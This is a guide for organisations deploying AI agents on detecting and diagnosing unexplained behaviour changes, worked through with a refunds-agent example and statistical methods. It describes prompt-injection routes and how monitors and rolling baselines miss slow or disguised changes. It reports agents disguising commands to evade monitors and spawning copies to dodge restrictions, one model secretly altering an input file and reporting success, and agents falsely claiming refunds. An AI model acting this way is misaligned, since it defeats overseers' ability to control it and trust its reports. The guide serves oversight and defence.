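# What a deployer should do about AI behavior anomalies it cannot yet explain

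## An AI agent's behavior changes and nobody yet knows why

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as reading records, running code or sending payments. Most current agents pair a large language model, which picks the next step, with ordinary software that carries it out. Organisations use agents for customer service, purchasing and computer maintenance, and log the agents' actions. Sometimes the logged behavior changes and nobody can say why. The organisation then has to choose between stopping the agent, calling in someone more senior and letting it carry on, usually well before anyone has an explanation.

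Suppose a retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent works through 10,000 customer sessions a day and has access to the customer database for this work. Occasionally it opens a customer record that the task doesn't need. It used to do this in 0.2% of sessions, or about 20 a day. Now it does so in 0.38%, or about 38 a day.

That is nearly double, but very easy to miss. The other 9,962 sessions contain no needless lookup, so the agent's average performance score would barely change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, presents a set of reliability measures and deliberately leaves safety violations out of the overall score. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% can still have a good average.

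An anomaly is a departure from the agent's usual behavior that is too large or too odd to explain by chance. Deciding whether 38 sessions instead of the usual 20 is an anomaly requires statistics, but we will assume for now that it is.

### What the deployer can see and change

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that runs an AI system in its own work or offers it to users, whether or not it built the model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, similarly describes a deployer as a body "using an AI system under its authority". The provider is the company that builds the model or supplies it to the deployer. The Act defines "provider" more broadly, so a retailer that commissions a refunds system and puts it into service under its own name could be both. The narrower sense is more useful for working out what went wrong, because it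 separates the people who can look inside the model from those who can't.

The retailer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. It also chooses the agent's tools and sets the permissions on each. It holds the telemetry, which is the log of the agent's tool calls, inputs, outputs, errors, costs and, where available, written reasoning.

How useful that record is depends on what the retailer decided months earlier to log and keep. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, not just the model, because the code that connects the model to its tools can cause trouble by itself. A count of tool calls tells the retailer only that 38 sessions included a needless lookup, while the full log also shows what the search tool returned just before the agent opened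 the second record. Microsoft's advice on responding to AI incidents points out that minimal logging and short retention protect users' privacy but also reduce the evidence. A retailer that deletes session text quickly to protect its customers may be unable to find out whose records the agent opened, or why.

The provider controls everything else. It holds the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), does the training, and usually runs the serving infrastructure (the machines and software that produce the model's answers). The deployer can't inspect any of this and can at most switch to another model, or to another version if the provider still offers one.

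The provider's systems can also change when the deployer has done nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude models answer worse in August and early September 2025. Customers could not have found these bugs by reading their own code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a second set of problems, in the spring of 2026. The company had lowered a default setting for how much the model reasons, shipped a faulty change to the handling of stored reasoning, and added a line to a system prompt. These changes affected its coding agent and the development kit that other companies use to build their own agents.

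Of all the telemetry, an investigator would most like to read the agent's written reasoning, but it is often unavailable. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, customers never receive the raw reasoning. They can get a summary written by a different model, but the company's newer models return an empty field unless the customer asks for the summary. A retailer that kept this default could therefore have no reasoning to read from the days it is investigating. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise states that developers cannot see the model's reasoning tokens through the programming interface. Even a full trace is only a clue because, as Ezell and colleagues note, the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action.

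This split is an industry-wide problem. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US federal agencies, gathered for NIST, the American standards agency. Participants complained of poor visibility into models and third-party applications, and of logs scattered across systems.

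### Four causes that look the same in the logs

Most engineers would first suspect a bug, which could be in the retailer's own code, in a tool, or on the provider's servers. Suppose an update breaks the filter on the customer search, so that a search by order number also returns customers with similar numbers. The agent opens one record, finds the wrong address and tries the next. A bug on the provider's side could have much the same result. The faulty change that Anthropic shipped in 2026 affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It deleted the agent's earlier reasoning again on every later turn, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. A refunds agent with that fault might well search records for something it had already found.

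In an attack, a person deliberately manipulates the agent. The best-known method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will read as part of its work. A customer could attach a complaint letter with a line telling the agent to compare the claim against every other account at the same address, then collect whatever details turn up in the reply. The attacker need not be a customer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a similar case in which an intruder takes over a scheduling component attached to a customer-support agent and from there reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another scenario, the audit logs look legitimate because the intruder acts under the agent's trusted identity.

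Another possible cause is data shift, a change in the agent's inputs or surroundings that involves no software fault or attacker. After a holiday, for instance, the retailer gets more gift returns, where the person asking for the refund is not the person who paid. The agent opens both people's records, and a counting rule written in a quieter month flags the second one as unnecessary. Changes that leave the meaning of the inputs untouched can matter too. Rabanser and colleagues reorder data fields, change date formats and rename parameters to test whether agents' performance drops. Data shift can still lead to harm. The agent may have had good reason to open the gift-giver's record but then passed the gift-giver's details to the wrong person.

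Misalignment means that the model pursues something, or accepts harms, that its developer and deployer did not intend, and it can happen without any scheming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots. A refunds agent with a target for settling claims quickly could do something milder, such as searching other customers' refund histories for a reason that was approved before and reusing it. Its settlement times would look good, even though it had read several strangers' records to achieve them. A new model version, or a new line in the prompt about speed, could suddenly make such behavior more common.

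All four of these can appear in the telemetry as the same entry: the agent used valid credentials to open a customer record that the refund did not require.

An anomaly can also have several causes at once. Ezell and colleagues draw on the study of industrial and aviation accidents, where investigators expect a chain of causes. They sort the causes of an agent's failure into design choices, circumstances and errors in the agent's own processing. In their example, an agent leaks private data both because it read a malicious web page and because it lacked a filter that should have caught the page. At the retailer, a flood of gift returns might be harmless unless a search filter is also broken, and an overly broad permission might go unused for a year until an attacker finds it.

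When an anomaly has more than one cause, fixing one can also hide another. For example, 12 of the 18 extra daily sessions might come from a bug and the other six from an attacker probing the system. Once the engineers fix the bug, the count drops from 38 to 26. That is close enough to the old 20 to look like an ordinary day, so the team could close the case while the attacker is still active.

### Pausing, escalating, watching

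The tests that distinguish these causes take time, and the agent is still handling sessions while they run. In workshops that Rao and colleagues report on, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". A deployer has three basic policies to choose from.

Pausing means stopping the agent, or a defined part of its work, until an authorised person lets it resume. Escalating means passing the anomaly to people with more authority or knowledge, who must then decide what to do. Keeping watch means leaving the agent running while collecting more evidence. This differs from doing nothing only if somebody actually collects the evidence and has decided in advance what would change their mind.

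Unlike the other two responses, escalation moves the decision to someone else and leaves open what the agent does in the meantime. If an analyst at the retailer emails the head of security on a Friday evening and changes nothing else, the retailer has in effect chosen to keep watching until Monday, while the agent handles 10,000 sessions a day. So the deployer also needs to choose an interim setting for the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favor a cautious one, and advise configuring agents to stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain.

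A deployer can restrict the agent instead of stopping it completely, which would also halt its low-risk work. In restricted mode the agent keeps working without its riskiest permissions. For example, it may read and draft but not make payments. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists several such restrictions: the deployer can have the agent simulate its actions without performing them, require human approval, or revoke its short-lived credentials, while preserving the state of the session for investigators. The six cyber agencies recommend that deployers build this in beforehand, so that unexpected behavior automatically reduces the agent's permissions.

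Which permission to cut depends on the anomaly. The retailer's refunds agent is opening 38 unneeded records a day, and it could keep doing so even if it lost its power to pay. To stop that, the retailer would also have to narrow the lookup tool so that it returns only the record attached to the order under discussion. Some gift returns would then fail and go to human staff, but the retailer can anticipate this.

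### Why the decision comes before the explanation

The period before an explanation matters because it can last for weeks. Anthropic began looking into the 2026 complaints in early March and had fixed all three problems by April 20. The reports were hard at first to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and the company needed over a week to find and confirm the cause of the stored-reasoning bug. The provider's own engineers had access to everything, so a deployer that sees only part of the system should not plan on being quicker. At 18 extra sessions a day, the agent would open a record it had no need to open in 756 sessions over a six-week investigation.

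First explanations can also be wrong. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Anthropic initially blamed one group of incidents more on operational failure than on misalignment, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation, but in September it judged that reasoning biased.

The harm may not stay at 18 sessions a day. If gift returns are the cause, it will probably fade as the season ends. If an attacker has just found a method that works, next week's number could be far higher, and each of those sessions would do more damage than an idle glance at an address. The retailer has to act without knowing which of these it faces, and the harm accumulates each day it waits to find out. Pausing the agent does harm too, because it takes the service away from 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them without the problem, so the retailer has to weigh one harm against the other.

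It helps to separate containment, which limits further harm before the cause is known, from attribution, which establishes what caused the anomaly. Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate in parallel. It also warns that an AI investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating a single defect, so a response process that requires certainty to proceed may stall permanently.

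Containment can come first because it often works whatever the cause is. A repair has to match the cause, so fixing the search filter won't stop an attacker, and blocking an attacker's account won't correct a misaligned model. But limiting the lookup tool to one record per order blocks most needless lookups, whether they come from a bug, an attack, gift season or the model's own shortcuts. The limit may have no effect if the permission check itself is broken, and in the Australian Signals Directorate's support-agent scenario, the agent keeps relying on old, stored authorisations. The retailer would therefore have to confirm that the new limit refuses a forbidden lookup.

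Containment also disturbs the evidence. Once the limit is in place, needless lookups should fall towards zero under all four causes, so the retailer can't use the fall to identify which one it had. To do that, it needs the sessions from before the change, along with the prompt, tool versions and permissions that were live at the time. It should copy all of them before anyone touches a setting.

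## Deciding whether the change is real

An agent that averages 20 needless lookups a day might make 14 on a quiet day and 27 on a busy one. A count of 38 could come from a fault in the agent or from ordinary variation. To tell which, the retailer needs a baseline, a record of how the agent normally behaves and how much that varies.

### What goes into a baseline

The retailer should log what the agent does as well as how its sessions turn out. *DriftGuard* (2026), which presents a method for catching agents whose stored memories have altered their behavior, measures the two separately. Its measure of actions covers the tool the agent picked, what it put into the call (whose record, which fields, which destination), and the sequence of calls. Its measure of outcomes covers the effect on security and on the finished task. The refunds agent can open a stranger's record and still pay the right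 customer the right amount, so a log of outcomes alone would show nothing wrong.

Ordinary operational figures, such as cost per session, errors, retries and network traffic, also belong in the baseline. In July 2026 the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test of AI agents' hacking abilities. The transfers led to the discovery that some agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, as AISI's *Incident Report* describes.

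*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that each count also needs a denominator. If the retailer's traffic doubled to 20,000 sessions a day, 40 needless lookups would be normal.

Even a rate can mislead if it mixes different kinds of work. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 daily sessions are normally gift returns, and these produce 10 of the 20 needless lookups. If gift returns rise to 1,450 a day while total traffic stays the same, they will produce 29 needless lookups and the remaining sessions about 9. The total rises from 20 to 38, although the agent handles each type of session as it did before. Separate baselines for each task type would show that the rate within each type hasn't changed. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework by researchers at the bank Barclays, likewise keeps a separate baseline for each goal an agent pursues.

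Splitting the count by customer can also reveal changes that are too small to notice in the daily total. Six extra lookups barely move a daily total of 20, but six from one account would stand out when most accounts never cause any.

The baseline also has to match the version of the system, including the model, prompt and tools. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence gathered on one configuration may no longer hold once any of these changes. After an update, the retailer has to check whether the old baseline still fits, and collect a new one if it doesn't.

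A deployer may not know that the version has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports two tests of ChatGPT-5, run two months apart under the same model name, between which the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations reversed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect some of these silent changes by sending a tiny fixed prompt every hour and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the first token (a word or piece of a word) of its response. This costs about 14 cents a year per model, but it only works where the provider reveals those probabilities.

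If the retailer splits its 20 daily lookups across 40 combinations of task and version, each combination averages one lookup every two days, which is too few to learn much from. It makes sense to split by only the few factors most likely to matter and to keep the overall total as well.

### How unusual is 38?

If every session has the same small chance of a needless lookup, independently of the others, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of its average. For an average of 20 that is about 4.5, which puts 38 about four standard deviations too high:

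(38 − 20) / 4.5 = 4

A count of 38 or more would turn up by chance on about one day in 4,600, or once every twelve or thirteen years. (The familiar bell curve would make it rarer still, but counts have a longer upper tail.)

Independence is a big assumption, though, because one confusing promotion can cause errors in dozens of the agent's sessions on the same day. Pan and colleagues checked this kind of assumption on California's records of self-driving cars leaving autonomous mode. Across four companies, the variance of the monthly counts was between 1.09 and 2.99 times what a Poisson model predicts. After correcting for this, they could no longer distinguish an apparent improvement at Waymo from no change.

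At the worst of those ratios, the retailer's standard deviation would be about 7.7, and 38 would be only 2.3 standard deviations above average, which is bad for a single day but hardly alarming. So the retailer should calculate the spread from its own history instead of relying on the square root. Suppose it does, and the result is about 4.5.

### Fifty chances to be wrong

The result also depends on how many other measures the retailer was tracking. Suppose it checks 50 independent measures each day and raises an alarm whenever one is more than three standard deviations from its average. If the measures follow a bell curve, each has a 0.27% chance of setting off a false alarm on a given day, so the retailer should expect 0.135 false alarms a day, or about one a week. Correlated measures produce false alarms in bunches, because one slow server can raise retries, cost and response time together.

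Raising the alert threshold to four standard deviations cuts this to about one false alarm a year if the measures follow a bell curve. If all 50 are counts like the needless lookups, it's closer to four a year, because counts like these have a longer tail. A single day at 38 is therefore weaker evidence than it looked. The easiest remedy is to check the next day's count. The retailer now has one specific suspicion to test, so the other 49 measures no longer matter, and a second day near 38 would be very hard to explain by chance.

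Setting alarm thresholds from a short history makes false alarms much more likely, even if the alarms never went off in testing. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) simulates 12 measures, each with a threshold just high enough to stay silent on two healthy stretches of data. On fresh healthy data, the individual measures gave false alarms between 4% and 58% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the 12 went off was 98.5%.

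*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* dealt with the same problem by setting a very high threshold. It monitored 189 model endpoints hourly for over four months, or roughly half a million checks. At three standard deviations, chance alone would have produced hundreds of alarms, so it required 12, along with a minimum absolute size. That threshold suits an industry survey better than a retailer, which would miss most of the changes it cares about.

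### Adding up small excesses

Checking each day separately wastes information. Several fairly high days in a row can be more telling than one very high day, and the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, makes use of this. It keeps a running total of the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the count on day t, S_t is the running sum, and k is an allowance subtracted every day. The sum never goes below zero, so a long quiet spell can't cancel out a later rise. The alarm sounds when the sum passes a threshold, h.

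The right allowance depends on the change the retailer wants to catch. For a Poisson count that may have risen from 20 a day to 40, it is

k = (40 − 20) / ln(40/20) ≈ 28.9

The allowance is the count that would be equally likely at either rate, so a higher count is evidence for 40 a day and a lower one is evidence for 20. Suppose the retailer's last four daily counts were 20, 31, 34 and 38. The first is below the allowance, so the sum stays at 0. The next three raise it to 2.1, 7.3 and 16.4.

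Because 40 is twice 20, each point in the sum doubles the relative likelihood of the higher rate. A sum of 16.4 means that the last three counts are almost 90,000 times as likely at 40 a day as at 20. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the resets make the starting point depend on the counts, but the three days together are still far stronger evidence than any one of them.

Raising the threshold, h, reduces false alarms but delays detection. With h at 5, the alarm would sound on the third day, and with h at 10, on the fourth. For this test, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 2^h days, which is 32 days at a threshold of 5 and nearly three years at 10. The true waits are usually longer. A real rise to 40 adds about 11 points a day, so the alarm would sound in about two days even with a threshold of 20.

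Alarms perform worse on real data. *KAISEN* (2026) reports a test of cumulative-sum alarms on models that predict patients' risk of disease, with 48 simulated runs at each threshold. At the most sensitive threshold, four standard deviations, the alarm caught the planted change in 41 runs and missed it in seven. Doubling the threshold to eight cut the false alarms from 59 to 11, but the average delay rose from 1.46 to 2.87 monitoring windows and the number of changes caught fell to 38.

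A test tuned for a large rise can also miss a small one. In the earlier example, fixing the bug lowered the daily count from 38 to 26, but an attacker was still active. At 26 a day, a sum with an allowance of 28.9 keeps falling back to zero. For a rise from 20 to 26, the allowance should be about 22.9. The sum then gains about three points a day and raises the alarm in a little over a week, with the same three-year guarantee against false alarms. The retailer can run both versions side by side, though this adds another source of false alarms.

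### AI monitors that read whole sessions

Counting can only detect behaviors that someone has thought to count. The alternative is to have a second AI model read the full record of each session and flag anything suspicious for a person to check.

OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (March 2026) describes a monitoring system that covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic. The monitor, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads everything the agent saw and did, including its written reasoning, which outside deployers usually can't get. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The system caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. As of publication, OpenAI had found no sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

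How reassuring that is depends on what the monitor misses. OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had reported independently, but the research organisation GovAI objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to plant realistic synthetic attacks and publish how many reach a human reviewer, how many the reviewer escalates, and how long the process takes. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged session before anyone sees it.

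Newer measurements suggest that some misses are severe. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that tell a customer a refund has gone through when the database shows no refund. Such false claims accounted for nearly half of all failures in simulated airline and retail work. Advani asked five AI models to spot them under several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The models tended to accept claims from agents that signed off confidently. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, the best AI judge found 13% of the false claims, while a simple detector based on word frequencies found 72%. About half of the detector's flags were wrong.

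The AI judges in that study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models probably do better. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, more capable judges caught more real problems with fewer false alarms. But for refunds, checking the payments database is better than even the most careful reading.

Simple rules can also miss faults. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested one rule on 374 tool calls that researchers had corrupted while keeping the format valid. The rule flagged 3.2% of those runs and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without the corruption, so it wasn't detecting the fault. The corrupted calls ran normally and produced no error. A needless customer lookup also runs without error and returns a valid record, so a simple rule may miss it.

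Even an accurate AI monitor could easily miss the retailer's change. Suppose it catches 90% of needless lookups and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. On an ordinary day it would raise about 118 flags, 100 of them false. After the rise to 38 lookups it would raise about 134. That increase is only about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with four in the direct count. The retailer is better off counting the lookups in the log and saving the AI monitor for behavior that it can't define in advance.

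The deployer also has to measure the monitor's errors on its own sessions. A random sample contains too few faults for this. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of a sample with only two defects, where a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Planting known faults avoids this problem. Published scores are a poor substitute, since few of these tools have had a long trial on live traffic. *MI9* detected 99.8% of violations, but Google's Gemini models wrote the test scenarios and logs, and the model that wrote the scenarios also graded the results. The drift detector in *Nautilus Compass* (2026) scored 0.92 on its creators' test set, but at the time it was used only by its creators and in one small private deployment.

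### What the counts miss

Some acts are so serious that a single case needs an immediate response, such as the refunds agent emailing a customer list to a stranger. The deployer doesn't need to work out first whether that is above the usual rate. One case is weak evidence about the rate anyway. After 10,000 sessions without such an act, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, so the first one may not reflect any change in the agent. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends the most robust detection where the stakes are high, the action is hard to undo, or the agent has broad freedom to use tools and memory. For the retailer, that means writing a short list of forbidden acts, such as exporting records in bulk or paying an account unconnected to the order, and sounding an alarm on the first attempt.

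A metric can also stay steady while the agent's way of reaching it changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them shift. Similarly, a refund rate could stay flat while the agent starts paying the wrong people. Somebody has to read a sample of sessions from time to time, including ones that no monitor flagged.

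Users notice things that nobody thought to measure. Sheahan had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse, and these conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. Complaints are a useful warning of slow, rude or wrong answers, but they would be nearly useless for detecting needless lookups, because the person whose record the agent opened isn't in the conversation and doesn't know it happened.

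Deployers should also record testers' unease, even if the testers can't quantify it. Some of OpenAI's testers felt that a 2025 update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it because its measurements looked good.

A baseline that updates automatically can come to include the anomaly. Many monitoring systems compare today with the last few weeks, so that ordinary growth and seasonal changes don't set off alarms. But if the agent makes 38 needless lookups a day for a month, a 30-day baseline rises to 38 and the alarm stops. A slow rise might never trigger it. If the daily count grew by one each week, it would take 18 weeks to go from 20 to 38, and on a typical day the count would be only about two above its four-week average.

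*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated groups of agents, one of which gradually began giving bad answers. A rolling baseline showed the change clearly when it took 100 steps, but when it took 800, the strictest alarm setting hardly distinguished it from normal operation. A cumulative sum doesn't solve the problem if it uses the same rolling baseline. A fixed baseline would catch the slow change, but it set off repeated false alarms as the agents learned from a changing environment. Helm and colleagues suspect that no monitor can avoid both problems against every attacker.

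A deployer can keep both a rolling baseline and a fixed one, and compare them. It can use the rolling baseline for day-to-day alarms and take the fixed one from a period whose sessions people have checked. If the rolling average has crept from 20 to 26 and nobody can explain why, the deployer should investigate even though no alarm has sounded. The fixed baseline should change only after a named person has reviewed the new behavior and judged it acceptable.

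## Finding out whether it is a bug, an attack, a data shift or misalignment

Once the retailer knows that the rise in needless lookups is real, it can start testing the four possible causes. It makes sense to begin with the quick tests, since some take minutes and use existing records, while others can occupy a team for weeks. No single test is decisive, because each cause can produce the same result as another on at least one test. The table lists the results each cause would usually produce. The tests are ordered roughly from fastest to slowest, except that questioning the model comes last. It is quick, but the engineers need the other tests to check the model's answer.

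| Test | Bug | Attack | Data shift | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the start with the change log | Starts at a release | No link to releases | Follows a season or sale | Often starts with a new model or prompt |
| Split by account, region and version | Follows the software version | Clusters in a few accounts | Clusters in one kind of request | Follows the model or prompt version |
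| Old inputs, today's system | Rise returns | Usually no rise | No rise | Rise may return |
| Today's inputs, old system | Usually no rise | Rise often remains | Rise remains | Rise may disappear |
| Search for planted instructions | Nothing | Suspicious text in flagged sessions | Nothing | Nothing |
| Rerun with one fact altered | Stops when the tool returns the right record | Stops without the planted text | Stops when buyer and claimant match | Survives those edits, but may respond to a change of goal |
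| Question the model | May mention the odd tool result | May repeat the planted instruction | Often gives a sensible reason | May admit it, deny it or justify it |

### Dates and groups

The first jump in the retailer's daily count was from 20 to 31, so the change probably arrived between those two days. An engineer can list everything the company released in that window, including code, tool updates, permission changes, prompt edits and new model versions.

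When an anomaly starts on the same day as a release, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the company releases changes. If it releases on five days out of seven, an attack that began on a random day would have a 71% chance of coinciding with a release. With one release a fortnight, the chance is 7%, so a match is good evidence for a bug, or for misalignment introduced by a new model or prompt.

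Prompt edits deserve as much suspicion as code changes. Ezell and colleagues cite xAI's chatbot Grok, which in May 2025 began raising an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after a change to its system prompt. They also cite the GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. An engineer who undoes one change at a time could miss such a combination. The retailer's log also won't include changes the provider makes.

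The next step is to see where the 18 extra lookups fall. If a new version of the search tool handles half the traffic and causes all of them, its 5,000 sessions should contain about 28 needless lookups and the other 5,000 about 10. An attacker's lookups would probably come from a handful of accounts, though a careful attacker could use many. If gift returns are the cause, the extra lookups will be in that category.

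Misalignment that came with a new model would appear across accounts and follow the version number, much as a bug would. Comparing groups of sessions can also mislead when the groups differ in other ways. If the new search tool launched first in a region where the gift season starts early, the new version and the season would affect the same sessions, making their effects hard to separate.

### Replaying old and new inputs

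A replay runs recorded inputs through a chosen version of the system. If last month's inputs produce the rise in today's system, something in the system has changed. If today's inputs produce it in last month's system, the change is in the inputs. The rise might also appear only when today's inputs go through today's system, for instance because gift returns are unusually high while a search filter is broken.

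The replay has to be large. A thousand sessions would contain about two needless lookups at the old rate and four at the new one, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 sessions, the retailer should see about 20 at the old rate or 38 at the new one. If it treats 29 or more as a rise, it will raise a false alarm about 3% of the time and miss a real rise to the new rate about 6% of the time.

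A replay must not pay refunds or email customers, so engineers often feed the agent recorded tool results instead of giving it live tools. That can hide the fault they are looking for. If an update broke the search filter, last month's recorded search results would bypass the broken filter, and the agent would appear to work normally. The retailer should run today's search tool on a copy of last month's database.

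This depends on what the retailer saved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post about investigating why models act as they do, says that investigators need at least the full message history and snapshots of the files. Those may not be enough if the agent used live outside services, and the post suggests having a language model simulate the missing responses. The provider must also still offer the old model. If it does, the retailer can test the same idea on live traffic by rolling back.

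### Updating on the result

Suppose the retailer's engineers initially put the probability of a bug at 55%, an attack at 20%, a data shift at 20% and misalignment at 5%. They replay last month's inputs through today's system, and the rise appears again. To update their probabilities, they need to judge how likely each cause was to produce that result.

The investigators estimate how likely the anomaly is to recur if they replay last month's messages through the current system. If the cause is a bug, they put the probability at 0.8, and not higher because some bugs only appear with particular inputs. The probability is 0.1 for an attack, because last month's messages came before the attacker's, and 0.05 for a data shift. For misalignment it is 0.5, because the problem might have arrived with a new model, in which case the replay would reproduce it, or it might only appear under the pressure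 of today's requests.

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood of the result, then divides by the total:

P(cause | result) = P(cause) × P(result | cause) / total

| Cause | Before | Likelihood | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 55% | 0.80 | 0.440 | 89% |
| Attack | 20% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 4% |
| Data shift | 20% | 0.05 | 0.010 | 2% |
| Misalignment | 5% | 0.50 | 0.025 | 5% |
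| Total | 100% | | 0.495 | 100% |

The replay largely rules out an attack and a data shift, but it leaves the probability of misalignment almost unchanged. The replay result has a probability of 0.5 if misalignment is the cause, close to the average of 0.495 across all the causes. An engineer who sees 89% next to "bug" could easily think the test had ruled out everything else.

The figure for the attack depends on how the engineers set up the replay. If the attacker planted text in the agent's stored memory, or in a help article that the agent retrieves, that text is part of today's system and the replay will include it. If that raised the attack's likelihood figure from 0.1 to 0.6, the probability of an attack after the replay would still be 20%, and the probability of a bug would be only 74%. So the engineers should check that they restored last month's documents and memory along with the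 messages.

The calculation also assumes a single cause. In the earlier example, a bug produced 12 of the extra lookups and an attacker produced six. A replay would then give about 32 lookups, which is enough to count as a rise, and the engineers would blame the bug for all 18 extra lookups. To notice that six are missing, they would have to replay several days of traffic and check whether the rise is as large as the original.

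### Searching for planted instructions

Looking for an attacker's text takes longer because somebody has to decide what to look for. Obvious candidates are sentences addressed to an AI, text a human reader wouldn't see, and requests that have nothing to do with a refund. Ezell and colleagues note that an attacker can also hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads before using the tool. The search therefore has to cover tool descriptions, attachments and retrieved documents as well as customers' messages.

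A company with 10,000 sessions a day may well receive some injection attempts that fail, so finding a suspicious line isn't enough to show that an attack caused the anomaly. The retailer should check how often the same line appears in ordinary sessions. If it appears in 15 of the 38 flagged sessions and in three of 1,000 others, it is a strong lead. Finding no suspicious line is weaker evidence against an attack, since an attacker can word an instruction like a normal complaint.

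A model can also change its behavior because it suspects an attack. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results after testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in the real ones. Anthropic found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection and was ignoring it, as it had been trained to do, although its behavior looked like deception. A refunds agent could react just as strangely to an honest customer whose letter resembles an attack.

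### Changing one fact

A more precise test is to restart a session partway through with one thing changed. For the refunds agent, an engineer would take a flagged session and rerun it 50 times from just before the needless lookup. Suppose the agent opens the record in 30 of those runs. The engineer then makes one edit and runs it another 50 times.

If the lookups stop when the search result contains only the right customer, the search tool is causing them. The engineer can test for an attack by deleting a suspicious line, for gift returns by giving the buyer and the claimant the same name, and for misalignment by removing the prompt's line about settling claims quickly. A fall from 30 lookups to 10 would be far too large to be chance, but a fall from 30 to 25 would be very weak evidence.

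It's also better to test several flagged sessions than one, starting with whichever group contains most of the increase. On a day with 38 needless lookups, about 20 would have happened anyway, so a flagged session picked at random is slightly more likely to be ordinary noise than part of the rise. An engineer who tests only that session could spend a day correctly explaining a lookup that has nothing to do with the rise.

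When a behavior has several causes, each edit to the input may change it only partly. Aditya and Gerson, two researchers in the MATS program, gave the model Kimi K2.5 a fundraising email to improve and a legal file revealing that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance. The model raised the issue 65% of the time. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single edit. The researchers had to combine several edits to reduce the rate to about 3%, and some influences became visible only after they removed stronger ones.

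They also warn that it can be hard to know what an edit has changed. Deleting a suspicious line from a complaint letter also makes the letter shorter and perhaps less angry, and either change might affect the agent. For comparison, the engineer can delete a harmless line of similar length from the original letter.

### Asking the agent

Asking the agent why it opened the record takes only a minute and may produce a useful lead, but the engineer shouldn't believe the answer without checking it. In the fundraising test, Kimi K2.5 cited many motives at once, and the one it cited most wasn't the one with the largest measured effect.

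A model may also fail to reveal a behavior it has. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty or exaggerated deference to the user, that the models do not disclose when asked.

Specific questions can work better than open ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI company where Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment and secretly replaced its input file with zeros. The model's status report said the run had completed successfully and didn't mention the replacement. When the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved file and whether the summary had omitted any local changes, the model admitted what it had done. So an engineer at the retailer should ask the agent which records it opened and which of them the refund required. The engineer can then check at least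 the first answer against the log.

### Confusion or intent

If the engineers find a broken filter and the lookups stop when they fix it, they don't need to explain the model's motives. But if the lookups continue after every edit that tests an innocent explanation, they need to find out whether the model misunderstood its task or knew it was breaking a rule. If it misunderstood, a clearer instruction or a simple block may be enough, but if it knew, it may look for a way around the block.

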